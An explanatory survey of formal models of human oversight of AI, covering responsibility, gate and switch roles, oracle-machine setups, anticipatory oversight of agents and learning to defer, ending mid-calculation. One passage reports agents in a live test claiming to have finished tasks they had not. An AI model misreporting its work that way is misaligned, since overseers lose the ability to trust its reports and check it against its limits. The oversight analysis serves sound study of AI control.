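# Formal models of human-in-the-loop systems: how they assign roles and responsibility between people and AI

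## What is a human in the loop, and what does it mean to hold one responsible?

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in, or can stop, a decision process that a computer otherwise runs. The idea comes from supervisory control, a field of engineering in which researchers spent decades studying operators who start an automated process, watch what it reports and step in when it goes wrong. Rahwan (2017) recounts in *Society-in-the-Loop* how the idea then spread to computer interface design and later to machine learning. Along the way, people began to use the phrase more loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation.

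Companies and lawmakers mostly think of a human in the loop as someone like the manager. They put a person into an AI decision process to review, approve or supervise, and they expect that person to answer for the result. Formal models describe these arrangements in mathematics or logic, precisely enough to work out what the person decides, how much that decision changes the outcome and whether the person is to blame.

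### A lender and its scoring model

Take a lender that uses AI to handle applications for personal loans. A vendor supplies a model that turns each application into a score. A manager at the lender sets the rules: the cut-off below which the lender refuses, which applications a person looks at, and how many minutes that person has for each. A reviewer looks at some or all of the applications and can change the result. Now suppose that a clerk mistypes the age of a 34-year-old applicant, the software treats him as a minor, and he gets a refusal. (The error is Rahwan's example of something a person might catch, from the applicant's photograph.)

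The decision process here is the whole chain from the application to the letter that tells the applicant yes or no. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, counts review procedures, purchasing practices and staff incentives as parts of an AI system. On that view, the manager's rule about minutes per file is a component of the system, just as the scoring software is. The law may define the decision more narrowly. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, before any lender has acted on it.

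The reviewer can have one of two roles in this chain. In a gate role, no letter can go out until she acts. In a switch role, letters go out by default and she can stop or change them. Baum and Laux call these roles constitutive and corrective, respectively. The manager has neither role for any single application. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a position like his as "over the loop", where a person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and warns that someone in that position notices harm to an individual late.

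Under the EU AI Act, the vendor is the provider because it develops the AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The lender is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The reviewer and the manager work for the deployer but are neither providers nor deployers themselves, which matters for deciding who has to pay.

### Four senses of "responsible"

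Suppose the applicant with the mistyped age complains, and someone at the lender replies that the reviewer is responsible for refusals. "Responsible" could mean at least four things here. The distinction between these senses comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to AI systems.

| Sense | Meaning | What it asks about the reviewer |
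|---|---|---|
| Role responsibility | Duties that come with an assigned position | Was it her job to catch wrong refusals? |
| Causal responsibility | How far someone's action made a difference to the outcome | Would the applicant have got a different letter if she had acted differently? |
| Liability | A legal obligation to pay compensation or suffer a penalty | Can the applicant, or a prosecutor, win a case against her? |
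| Moral responsibility | Being an appropriate target of praise or blame | Did she have enough control and knowledge to deserve blame? |

On Porter and colleagues' account, some senses of responsibility depend on others. A person is liable or morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, and liability also requires a legal duty. Neither causing the harm nor having the duty is enough for liability. In the common-law tort of negligence, for instance, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Moral responsibility also requires that the person could in practice have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. If the reviewer never opened the file, it is hard to see how she could reasonably have foreseen it. If she opened the file,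 saw a photograph of a grown man beside a child's age and clicked through, she probably could have.

Porter and colleagues also hold that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but cannot have legal or moral duties, be liable or deserve blame. So the scoring model may well be the main cause of the refusal, but only the people and organisations around it can be liable or deserve blame for it.

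Causal responsibility comes in two versions. Porter and colleagues use a threshold, under which an actor is causally responsible if what they did was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. At a gate the reviewer always meets this threshold. The low score, the cut-off rule and her click together produced the letter, and the first two would not have been enough without the click. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree, measured by how much the person's actions shift the distribution of outcomes. The degree is more useful for comparing designs, since the threshold gives the same result for a careful reviewer and one who clicks "confirm" on everything.

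In this second version, a person can have role responsibility with almost no causal responsibility, and Douer and Meyer describe several ways this can happen. The reviewer's job description may make her answerable for wrong refusals that only the manager can reverse. She may have the authority to reverse them but be unable to use it well, because her screen shows a score without the information she needs to judge whether it is right. Or she may have both the authority and the information but, given the odds, have little to contribute.

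Some invented numbers make the last case concrete. Say the model refuses 1,000 applications a week and 20 of those refusals are mistakes. The reviewer holds a switch role, has time to open 50 refused files picked at random, and recognises a mistake half the time when she sees one. (Assume she never reverses a correct refusal.) The number of mistakes she puts right in an average week is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5

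so 19.5 of the 20 wrong refusals stand. Her duty covers all 20. The formula also shows whose choices produced the result. The model largely fixes the error rate of 0.02, the manager chose the sampling rate of 0.05, and even the last factor depends partly on what the vendor and the lender put on her screen. If the manager let her open every file and she kept the same eye for mistakes, she would correct 10 a week, twenty times as many, without having become any better at her job.

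Porter and colleagues propose that an assigned duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Her duty to "catch all wrong refusals" is clear enough, but nobody could achieve it with 50 files a week. If the manager also rates her on files per hour, it conflicts with her duty to work quickly.

### Answering to someone

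Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a widely used account from the study of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, although people often use "accountable" as a synonym for "responsible". The actor must explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the refused applicant, the forum might be the lender's complaints board, a regulator or a court.

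We can check parts of the claim that a reviewer is accountable in Bovens's sense by asking to whom she must explain herself and whether she has the information to do so. A reviewer who saw only a score can tell the complaints board that the score was low, but not why it was low. A reviewer can also be accountable in this sense without having done anything wrong, since the forum may accept her explanation.

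Rahwan gives two reasons for having a person in the loop. The person can spot and correct the system's errors, and can also be the accountable party, who bears the consequences of a mistake and so has an incentive to prevent it. The second reason depends on the first, because an incentive to prevent mistakes does little for the applicant if the reviewer cannot find them. An organisation can nevertheless make the reviewer accountable by putting her initials on the letter, even if she cannot spot or correct the system's errors.

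### Three problems

The worry behind much of this literature is that harm might occur with nobody responsible for it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that we may hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that states how it will behave. An operator who follows the manual takes on responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. This division fails when a machine keeps learning in use. In one of his examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in a tower and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery. Matthias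 uses the term "responsibility gap" for the class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps can be closed.

Putting a human in the loop looks like the obvious remedy. Matthias considers it in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, where a human expert would verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He calls this "the trivial solution" and rejects it because the program is meant for places that have no such expert, and nobody would need the machine if every machine could have one. His objection does not fit the lender, which has people who can read applications and bought the model so that they would not have to read every one. Their time is limited, but the lender can decide how much of it to pay for.

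If it pays for very few and keeps the reviewer anyway, there is somebody to hold responsible, but it may be the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility may land on a human "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system". This person is a moral crumple zone, who absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

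Elish's best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish says that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she argues that they received a disproportionate share of the blame. Public accounts largely left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. She works from a handful of famous accidents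 and the reporting on them, so her article shows that this happens and how, but not how often.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes the misplaced blame look deserved. Psychologists have studied it since at least 1999, when *Does automation bias decision-making?* appeared. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) cites that article in its discussion of human-machine teams. If 980 of the lender's 1,000 refusals are correct, a reviewer who confirms all of them unread is right 98% of the time, which may be why the bias is so easy to fall into. Her record looks fine until someone complains about one of the other 20, and then the file shows that she approved the refusal.

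Gate and switch roles degrade in different ways. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a reviewer who approves each decision starts rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while one who monitors for exceptions becomes less vigilant over time. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), routine approval at a gate provides no human oversight at all, if oversight means monitoring and intervention by a person who is prepared and able to reduce the system's risks.

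The three problems reinforce each other. Fear of a responsibility gap leads an organisation to put a person in the loop, automation bias keeps that person from checking much, and after a harm they become the crumple zone because they are the easiest to blame.

### What a formal model adds to a policy sentence

A policy on automated lending might say that "a human makes the final decision", but that sentence could describe very different systems. At one lender, the reviewer sees a score and a "confirm" button, and the letter is not sent until she clicks it. At another, she has sixty seconds to object before the letter is sent. At a third, she reads the whole file and chooses between a refusal, a smaller loan and the full amount. A fourth lender's software could even ask for her opinion and then discard it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this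 last possibility with a model in which a question to the human counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs.

Anyone writing a formal model has to choose between these readings, because the model must specify what the reviewer sees, what she can do and how the software responds to each action. Chiodo and colleagues hope that such models will give regulators a consistent way to examine these arrangements and leave companies less room for token ones. They admit that real systems are difficult to sort into their categories, because showing that a process really depends on the person requires analysing the whole computation, not just a single example.

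Such models compute three things. The first is who acts when, such as whether the reviewer must click before the letter goes out and how many real questions reach her before then. The second is how much each party affects the result. The half a correction per week above is a crude measure of this, and Douer and Meyer use information theory to build a general one. Applying it to autonomous weapons, they find that the human's share is often low even when the human has major functions, and conclude that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading. Their measure assumes that the system is stable and that the analyst knows its probabilities, which are hard conditions for a lender to meet because its applicants change with the economy.

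The last question is who is to blame afterwards. The usual starting point is to count how far a person's action was from deciding the outcome. In one model that Douer and Meyer describe, a person's causal responsibility for a past outcome is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for that person's action to become decisive. Suppose a refusal stands unless two reviewers both object, and neither does. Each reviewer's objection would have changed the outcome only if the other had also objected, so N is 1 and each reviewer's responsibility is 1/2. If a single objection had been enough, N would be 0 and each reviewer's responsibility would be 1. The number is the same whether a reviewer studied the file or never opened it, so a model of blame has to represent what people knew as well as what they did.

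## How do formal models define the person's role?

Engineers used to describe a person's role by grading how much the machine does without them. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, drew up a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts by itself, ignoring the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The lender's software might rate high on gathering and analysing, because it fetches an applicant's bank records and computes a score by itself, but lower on choosing, because it only proposes a refusal.

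The scheme was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. But Jamieson and Skraaning report that models of this kind have shown little value in predicting how well people perform on complex process-control tasks.

Baum and Laux raise a different objection, that adjacent levels on the scale can give the person different kinds of role. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the lender's reviewer is off sick, no refusals go out that day at level 5, but all of them do at level 6. Baum and Laux still think the scale is useful for measuring degrees of automation, but they want a separate account of the kind of role the person has. The newer models define that role by what would happen if the person acted differently or did not act at all.

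### The person as an oracle

Chiodo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) took the main idea of their model, the oracle machine, from computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve in principle. An oracle machine is a program that can get answers from an outside source. The program writes a question, w, on a special tape. When it reaches one of certain marked states, the oracle replaces the question with an answer, f(w), and the program continues. Whatever is on that tape when the program stops is its output.

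The output depends on both the program and the oracle's answers. For each input, the program determines a tree of possible computations, which forks wherever different answers would lead to different next steps. The oracle's answers determine which path the program takes through the tree. At the lender, the vendor and the manager build the program, and the reviewer supplies the answers.

Chiodo and colleagues call the human reviewer an "oracle", but they do not assume that she is always right. She may be tired, change her mind or flip a coin, and several people may take turns answering. The model assumes only that the developers cannot choose the answers. If they knew what she would say, or how she would work it out, they could program that in and do without her, although Chiodo and colleagues allow for cases where law or morality calls for a person's answer even though a machine could have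 produced one. The model therefore classifies the software around the reviewer and does not measure how good she is, so replacing a careful reviewer with a careless one does not change the classification.

Chiodo and colleagues use the tree to define a "real query" as a question to a person at which the program forks into branches that do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Suppose the lender's software asks the reviewer whether the applicant's photograph fits his stated age. If she answers "yes", the software refuses him. If she answers "no", it corrects the age and computes a new score, which could lead to either a refusal or an offer. The query is real because the possible outputs are {refusal} on one branch and {refusal, offer} on the other. If "no" only triggered an extra check and then the same refusal, the program would still fork, but the query would not be real.

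Whether a query is real depends on the whole program. In an example from the paper, a machine has to guess a whole number n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers m and k. It first asks whether m is even. Either answer leaves every n possible, so this query is not real. It then asks whether k is even. The two answers together settle whether n is even, so this second query is real. Without the question about m, the question about k would not have been real either.

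The definition has odd results when two people share a job. Suppose the lender runs a crude consistency check where two reviewers in turn mark a file "clear" or "doubtful". The software issues the refusal if their marks match and sends the file to the manager if they differ. Both outcomes are still possible after the first reviewer answers, so only the second reviewer faces a real query. Yet the two marks matter equally, and if the reviewers switched places, the other one would face the real query. Counting real queries therefore cannot measure each person's share in a result.

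### Three setups

Chiodo and colleagues use real queries to define three setups, each of which matches a notion from computability theory.

| Setup | Real queries | Mathematical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None: the person can let the program finish or halt it | Total function |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the person's answer is the output | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance | Turing reduction |

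A total function gives an output for every input. In trivial monitoring, the software computes such a function by itself, and the letter depends only on the application.

A reduction solves one problem with the help of an oracle for another. In a Turing reduction, the program can call the oracle any number of times and do its own work between calls. In a many-one reduction, it calls the oracle once, at the very end, and must return the answer unchanged. This last condition matters even when one call is enough. Given an oracle that can tell whether any program will run forever, a Turing reduction can determine whether a program will eventually stop by calling the oracle once and reversing its answer. No many-one reduction can solve this problem with the same oracle.

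Mathematicians usually start with a problem and ask which oracles would help to solve it. They consider a many-one reduction the stronger result because it needs so little help from the oracle. Chiodo and colleagues instead start with the person and ask what a machine could do with her help. From this perspective, involved interaction is the most powerful setup, because a program that can ask many questions can solve every problem that a single-question program can, and more.

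Some processes fall between the second and third rows of the table. Suppose the reviewer tells the software whether an applicant's job is permanent, and it then recalculates the score and issues the letter. She has answered one real query, but her answer is not the output, so this is neither an endpoint action nor an involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues know about this case and several like it, but they chose to study the simplest and most complicated ways of involving a person and leave the intermediate ones for later. A lender's own process could easily be one of the intermediate ones.

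### Planning a route

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the setups with a program that plans car journeys. In the simplest version, an example of trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, the program shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. In another version, an example of an endpoint action, the program shows several routes with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one.

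In an involved interaction, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The program asks when she is travelling, when she needs to arrive, what she has to bring and whether anyone is coming with her. It calculates between her answers, which affect what it asks next. At the end it may show her a route, suggest the train, propose a day closer to her sibling's birthday, or advise her not to travel because of the weather.

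Now take a planner that asks a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether speed matters more than fuel. It looks like the conversation about the sibling, but the program could work out a route for every possible combination of answers and show the driver all of them at once. There are

2^20 = 1,048,576

combinations. As far as the computation goes, one choice from that list does the same work as 20 answers, and the interview collapses into a single question. For the driver it is very different. At five seconds per item, the 20 questions take her 100 seconds, and reading the whole list would take about 61 days without sleep. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that anyone designing such a system has to consider human limits as well as computation.

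The example also shows that the setups are less distinct than the table suggests. The same trick works whenever there is an upper limit on the number of yes-or-no questions, even if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the program can list every possible path in advance. Most commercial software probably has such a limit, if only because sessions time out. Most real interviews could therefore be replaced in principle by a single menu. In practice the two still differ, because the menu would be too long for a person to get through.

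### Why a setup is hard to prove

Suppose a regulator wants to check a lender's claim that its reviewer performs an endpoint action. The regulator can read the software and confirm that it shows the reviewer one question and prints her answer. The regulator also has to show that the question gives her a real choice on every application, which is harder. For all scores below some cut-off, every option on her screen might be a refusal in slightly different words.

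The regulator can test a query by rerunning one file with a different answer. If the letter changes, the query is real for that file. If the letter stays the same, some other answer might still have changed it. To establish an involved interaction, the regulator has to show that the reviewer always gets more than one real query. This requires analyzing the whole program, which is much harder than showing that a person is present.

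A system can pass the formal test even if the person contributes nothing useful. Software that asks the reviewer "What is 1+1?" and acts on her reply has put a real query to her. Chiodo and colleagues accept this, but suspect that a string of pointless questions would not count as "meaningful" involvement under the law. They also worry about software that ignores a person's answers or acts against them. Their definition rules out software that ignores her, because her answers cannot change the output. But software that reverses every answer still puts real queries to her, since "yes" and "no" lead to different letters. The reviewer then influences the outcome without controlling it, because every "lend" becomes a refusal.

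### Do more questions make a system safer?

Chiodo and colleagues think involved interactions have the greatest potential to be safe and reliable, for four reasons. The person has more influence on the result, more opportunities to apply her values and judgement, and more chances to notice a problem before the final output. The process also becomes easier to follow, because each time the program requests her input, it has to express part of what it is doing in words a person can understand. They picture this as one large black box breaking up into a chain of smaller ones.

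These arguments are sensible, but Chiodo and colleagues have not tested whether they hold. They describe almost all of their results as theoretical. For the empirical part of their work, they consulted AI start-ups about how these arrangements fail, but did not compare one setup with another. The mathematics shows that a program with more access to an oracle can solve more problems, but not that a real program's questions will be good or that a tired person will answer them well.

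The argument about transparency is also weaker than it appears. If the software asks the reviewer whether a job is permanent, she learns that job security matters, but not whether her answer will move the score by 5 points or by 50.

More questions also create more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose the reviewer answers any given question wrongly 2% of the time, independently of the others, and that a single wrong answer spoils the result. With one question, 2% of results are wrong. With 20 questions the share is

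1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

or about a third. This is the worst case, because in a well-designed interview later questions would catch some of the earlier mistakes. Which effect wins out will depend on the system. Chiodo and colleagues themselves list fatigue, the build-up of bias over many decisions, and exchanges that are frequent but superficial among the risks of involved interaction, and they concede that longer exchanges make it harder to say whose decision caused a harm.

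Settling this would require giving the same applications to comparable reviewers, varying only the number of real questions, and counting the wrong letters. Until someone does that, "ask the person more" is a reasonable design hypothesis, but regulators should not treat it as established.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define the person's role by whether the process needs her, not by how many questions she answers. Their formal definitions of the two roles, gate and switch, are counterfactual. At a gate, the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. With a switch, the process produces one if nobody outside it intervenes, but she could prevent, modify or override the decision or the process itself. They use "decision" for any output, including a score or a recommendation.

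The person's role depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. A reviewer who must click before a refusal letter goes out is at a gate if the process is sending the letter, but she has no role if the process is producing the score, because the score exists before she opens the file. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own way around traffic. The driver is at a gate for lane changes and holds a switch for routing.

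A person with a switch may watch carefully and decide, correctly, to do nothing. Her watching then makes no causal difference to the letter that goes out, though Baum and Laux do not regard it as idle, since she would have stopped a bad letter. She is causally necessary only for the letters she changes, whereas a person at a gate is causally necessary for every decision. A complaint about a letter that the person with the switch let through is therefore a complaint that she did not intervene.

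Baum and Laux also distinguish three forms of the switch by when the person acts:

- Synchronous: she can step in before the decision takes effect, as when the reviewer has sixty seconds to stop a letter.
- Asynchronous: she looks at decisions afterwards and changes how the system handles later ones. A manager who reads the weekly log and moves the cut-off is doing this.
- Anticipatory: she sets limits before the system acts, such as a rule that the software may never refuse an applicant whose record contains a contradiction.

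Only the synchronous form can change the letter a given applicant receives. The manager's rules and weekly adjustments affect the process, so he can help correct the lender's decisions without having any role in a particular refusal.

A switch is synchronous if the person can still intervene in time, however long the wait. If refusal letters are held all week and sent on Friday whether or not anyone has looked at them, a reviewer who reads them on Thursday has a synchronous switch. Baum and Laux's own example of synchronous switches, decisions that an organisation releases "only after batch review", is less clear. If those decisions cannot go out until someone has reviewed them, Baum and Laux's definition would seem to make that person a gate.

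Baum and Laux distinguish the anticipatory form from ordinary design by three features. The limits the person sets apply to a live process, they are tailored to one particular deployment, and the person can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. A limit that nobody can revise is therefore part of the design. Without this distinction, any programmer might count as a human on the loop, because every design choice limits what a system will do later.

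### One sign-off, two classifications

Suppose software has written a refusal letter to an applicant, and a reviewer must click "approve" to send it or "stop" to block it. Chiodo and colleagues class this as trivial monitoring. Their model doesn't count a halt as an output, so her choice doesn't change the set of possible outputs. Baum and Laux class her role as a gate because the letter can't go out without her approval. They say explicitly that a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes.

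The usual labels are therefore reversed. Chiodo and colleagues equate trivial monitoring with having a human on the loop, while Baum and Laux would say that this reviewer is in the loop. Both classifications are valid because Chiodo and colleagues ask whether her answer can change what the letter says, while Baum and Laux ask whether the letter could exist without her. The table shows that these questions are independent by applying both to several versions of the lender.

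| What happens at the lender | Can she change what the letter says? | Does the letter need her? |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal waits until she approves or stops it | No: trivial monitoring | Yes: gate |
| The refusal goes out after sixty seconds unless she stops it | No: trivial monitoring | No: switch |
| The letter waits until she chooses a refusal, a smaller loan or the full amount | Yes: endpoint action | Yes: gate |
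| The refusal goes out after sixty seconds unless she substitutes another offer | Yes: endpoint action | No: switch |
| The software waits for her opinion and then ignores it | No: trivial monitoring | Yes: gate |

Each model leaves out a distinction that the other includes. Chiodo and colleagues treat an uninvited intervention the same as an answer to a question, because who started the exchange doesn't affect the computation. Their model therefore cannot distinguish a letter that is held until the reviewer responds from one that is sent without waiting for her. They acknowledge that this difference matters for evaluating safety. Baum and Laux's definition of a gate applies even when the software discards the reviewer's opinion, as long as it waits for her to type something. An auditor who wants to know what a reviewer actually does would need both models.

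Chiodo and colleagues leave halts out of the set of outputs so that the category of trivial monitoring isn't nearly empty. If "no letter" counted as an output, every program that pauses beside a stop button would contain a real query. But stopping the machine may be the most important thing a person does, and they themselves call it a crucial safety role. They also point out that a person needs only to recognise an error to abort a task, but must be as good at the task as the machine to correct it. For example, a reviewer who sees a photograph of a grown man beside a child's age can tell that something is wrong without knowing how much he can afford to borrow.

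The exclusion also makes the classification depend on what the analyst chooses to call an output. If the "stop" button is renamed "refer to a colleague" and the software forwards the file, the same click answers a real query. The route planner has the same problem. The program's advice to stay at home because of the weather is an output, but if the driver looks at the only route on offer and decides to stay at home, that is a halt and does not count.

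In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself. Chiodo and colleagues classify its human driver as a trivial monitor, although the driver could brake or take the wheel. Taking the wheel switched off the self-driving mode, so in their terms it halted the machine. Any steering that might have saved the pedestrian would have happened after the halt, outside the model's computation. It would be fairer to say that such a person has no influence over what the machine computes but may have a great deal over what happens. Baum and Laux's definition of a switch handles this case better because it treats preventing an output the same way as modifying one.

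### Thinking with the machine, or through it

Two reviewers can have the same role and the same controls but reach their judgements differently. One reads the payslips and bank statements, forms a view and then compares it with the score. The other has worked with the scoring model for years and thinks of applicants largely in terms of its scores, as a "strong 640" or a "weak 580". Baum and Laux call the first arrangement complementary intelligence and the second hybrid intelligence. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means. They acknowledge that this is a matter of degree and that how to measure it is an open question.

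This distinction is independent of the one between gates and switches. A judge who sees a risk score before deciding on parole is at a gate, but can weigh the score against her own reading of the case. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display is also at a gate, but sees boundaries between tissues that she could not see without it. A supervisor who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard is at a switch and relies on her own knowledge of the warehouse. An intensive-care clinician who can override an early-warning system is also at a switch, but has learned from that system what a patient in danger looks like.

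Hybrid judgement can help, as it does when the surgeon uses the display, but it becomes a problem when the person is there to check the machine. The clinician can override any alert, but if she has learned to judge danger by the system's criteria, she may well miss the same patients it misses. The same risk is a reason for the lender to hide the score until the reviewer has formed her own view, although that would slow her down.

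A similar tension arises when one person holds two roles. Baum and Laux argue that human oversight, which they define as having a person who is prepared and able to reduce a system's risks, always involves a switch: the overseer stands outside the process and can step in without taking part in every decision. They read the EU AI Act's requirement of effective oversight in a similar way. Someone in the gate role, who clicks "approve" all day, is part of the process. An organisation can also make her the overseer, but she would then be overseeing herself. If the lender's reviewer reports that the model has been refusing the wrong people since March, she is also reporting that she approved those refusals. The gate role gives her close knowledge of the system but reduces the distance she needs as an overseer.

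Baum and Laux offer two responses for organisations that cannot afford a separate person. One is to add layers, so that a second person looks at patterns across many decisions and a third checks compliance with the rules. The other is to design the software to make disagreement visible. For example, the lender could have a colleague decide a sample of the same files without seeing the score, then show the reviewer where their decisions differ. Baum and Laux do not claim that either response removes the conflict.

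### Setting limits in advance

Gates and synchronous switches both assume that a person can look at a decision before it takes effect. AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions towards a goal, offer few chances to do this. Baum and Laux suggest that agents' speed, scale and opacity may make it impossible to react in time, but that people can still set limits in advance. They develop the idea with two co-authors in a later paper, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If a person checks every action, the agent is no longer autonomous and there is little point in using it, but if she checks only overall patterns, she may not find harm until it has happened.

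The main example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a professor who leads a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full slot. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the declined meetings are with students who need supervision. The professor would never have agreed to that pattern, and she could not have seen it in any single decision.

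In the older theory of supervisory control, Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five parts: planning the task, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues argue that agents make monitoring impractical, so the person's work shifts to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. A manager who delegates to an employee does similar work, but can rely on the employee's training and on conversation to convey what matters. A person delegating to an agent has to write much more of it down.

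A normative agenda is a written statement of the task's purposes, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a person. Suppose a lender replaces its scoring model with an agent that requests documents, checks them and negotiates terms. The purpose might be to lend to people who can repay, and one limit might be that the agent may not contact an employer without consent. A consideration might be that people with unusual paperwork deserve patience. The agent might also have to hand over any file in which the photograph and the age don't match.

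Writing the agenda counts as oversight only if changing the agenda would change the agent's behaviour, which is again a counterfactual test. The person must also repeatedly check what the agent has done against the agenda and revise the agenda. For this to work, the agenda has to preserve the reasons behind its rules, along with their exceptions. The person also has to be able to read the agent's record across many actions, not just one at a time, and revisions have to reach the agent quickly enough to affect what it does next.

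Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet these conditions in any demanding sense. They cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. An inspector who relied on such reports would be checking the agenda against false information. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and nobody can yet provide it, organisations should delay deploying them. They also warn that agendas and inspection logs can create an illusion of control, in which the paperwork is complete but the agent behaves no differently. Their account is philosophical and they tested no agents, so it is still unclear whether people can write adequate agendas.

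The anticipatory role does not replace gates and switches, since the agenda also states when to bring a person back in. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes a system built around this idea, a shared service that any agent in an organisation can call. Cheng and Cheng observe that continuous human intervention would cancel out the efficiency gained by automation. The organisation therefore specifies in advance which conditions trigger a call (such as a large sum of money or low confidence in the model's answer), who receives it, what that person may do and through which channel they reply. If the person may approve or reject the agent's proposal, the system has a gate, but only for cases that meet the conditions.

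Cheng and Cheng also propose adjusting the conditions over time. They suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, it may be safe to automate those actions. But repeated approvals can mean either that the agent is doing well or that the reviewer has stopped checking. A reviewer who confirmed every refusal without reading it would produce a record that, under this rule, could justify removing the review.

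## Which cases should go to the person and which to the machine?

Cheng and Cheng leave each organisation to decide which conditions should bring a person in. Machine learning researchers have tried to calculate those conditions. They study deferral, in which the machine passes some cases to a person and decides the rest itself, and they look for the rule under which the two together make the fewest mistakes. At the lender, the reviewer would have a gate role for the applications the software refers to her, and no role for the others unless the lender also gave her a switch.

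### The objective

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the version of the problem that later papers build on. The software has to learn two functions. The classifier, h, turns an application x into a decision. The rejector, r, looks at the same application and returns 0 if the classifier's decision stands, or 1 if the case goes to the person. Let y be the correct decision, m the person's decision and c the cost of one referral. The quantity to minimise is

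L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · (1{m ≠ y} + c) ]

where E is the average over all applications, and 1{...} equals 1 if the statement inside the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Only one half of the formula applies to any given application. If the machine keeps it, the loss is 1 for a wrong decision. If the reviewer gets it, the loss is 1 for a wrong decision, plus c for her time. The unit of c is one mistake, so if a wrong letter costs the lender £500 on average and a review costs £20, c is 0.04.

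The best rule compares the two halves for a single application. The software should refer the application if its own chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than c. The rule uses her chance of error on applications like this one, which may be very different from her average.

### A thousand applications

Suppose the lender's software is confident about 800 of 1,000 applications and gets 2% of those wrong. It is uncertain about the other 200 and gets 30% of those wrong. The reviewer gets 10% of either group wrong. Since her error rate is higher than the software's on the confident cases and lower on the uncertain ones, the software should decide the confident cases and refer the uncertain ones to her. The last row of the table changes only the reviewer's error rate on the uncertain cases.

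| Who decides | Errors in 800 confident cases | Errors in 200 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Reviewer alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Deferral | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Deferral, if she errs on 25% of uncertain cases | 16 | 50 | 66 |

In the third row, the machine alone makes 76 errors and the person alone makes 100, but together they make only 36. If c is 0.04, the 200 referrals add the equivalent of 8 errors to the loss, bringing it to 44, still far below 76. Referring the uncertain cases is worthwhile as long as c is below 0.20.

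In the last row, most of the gain is gone. Deferral saves

200 × (0.30 − the reviewer's error rate on the uncertain cases)

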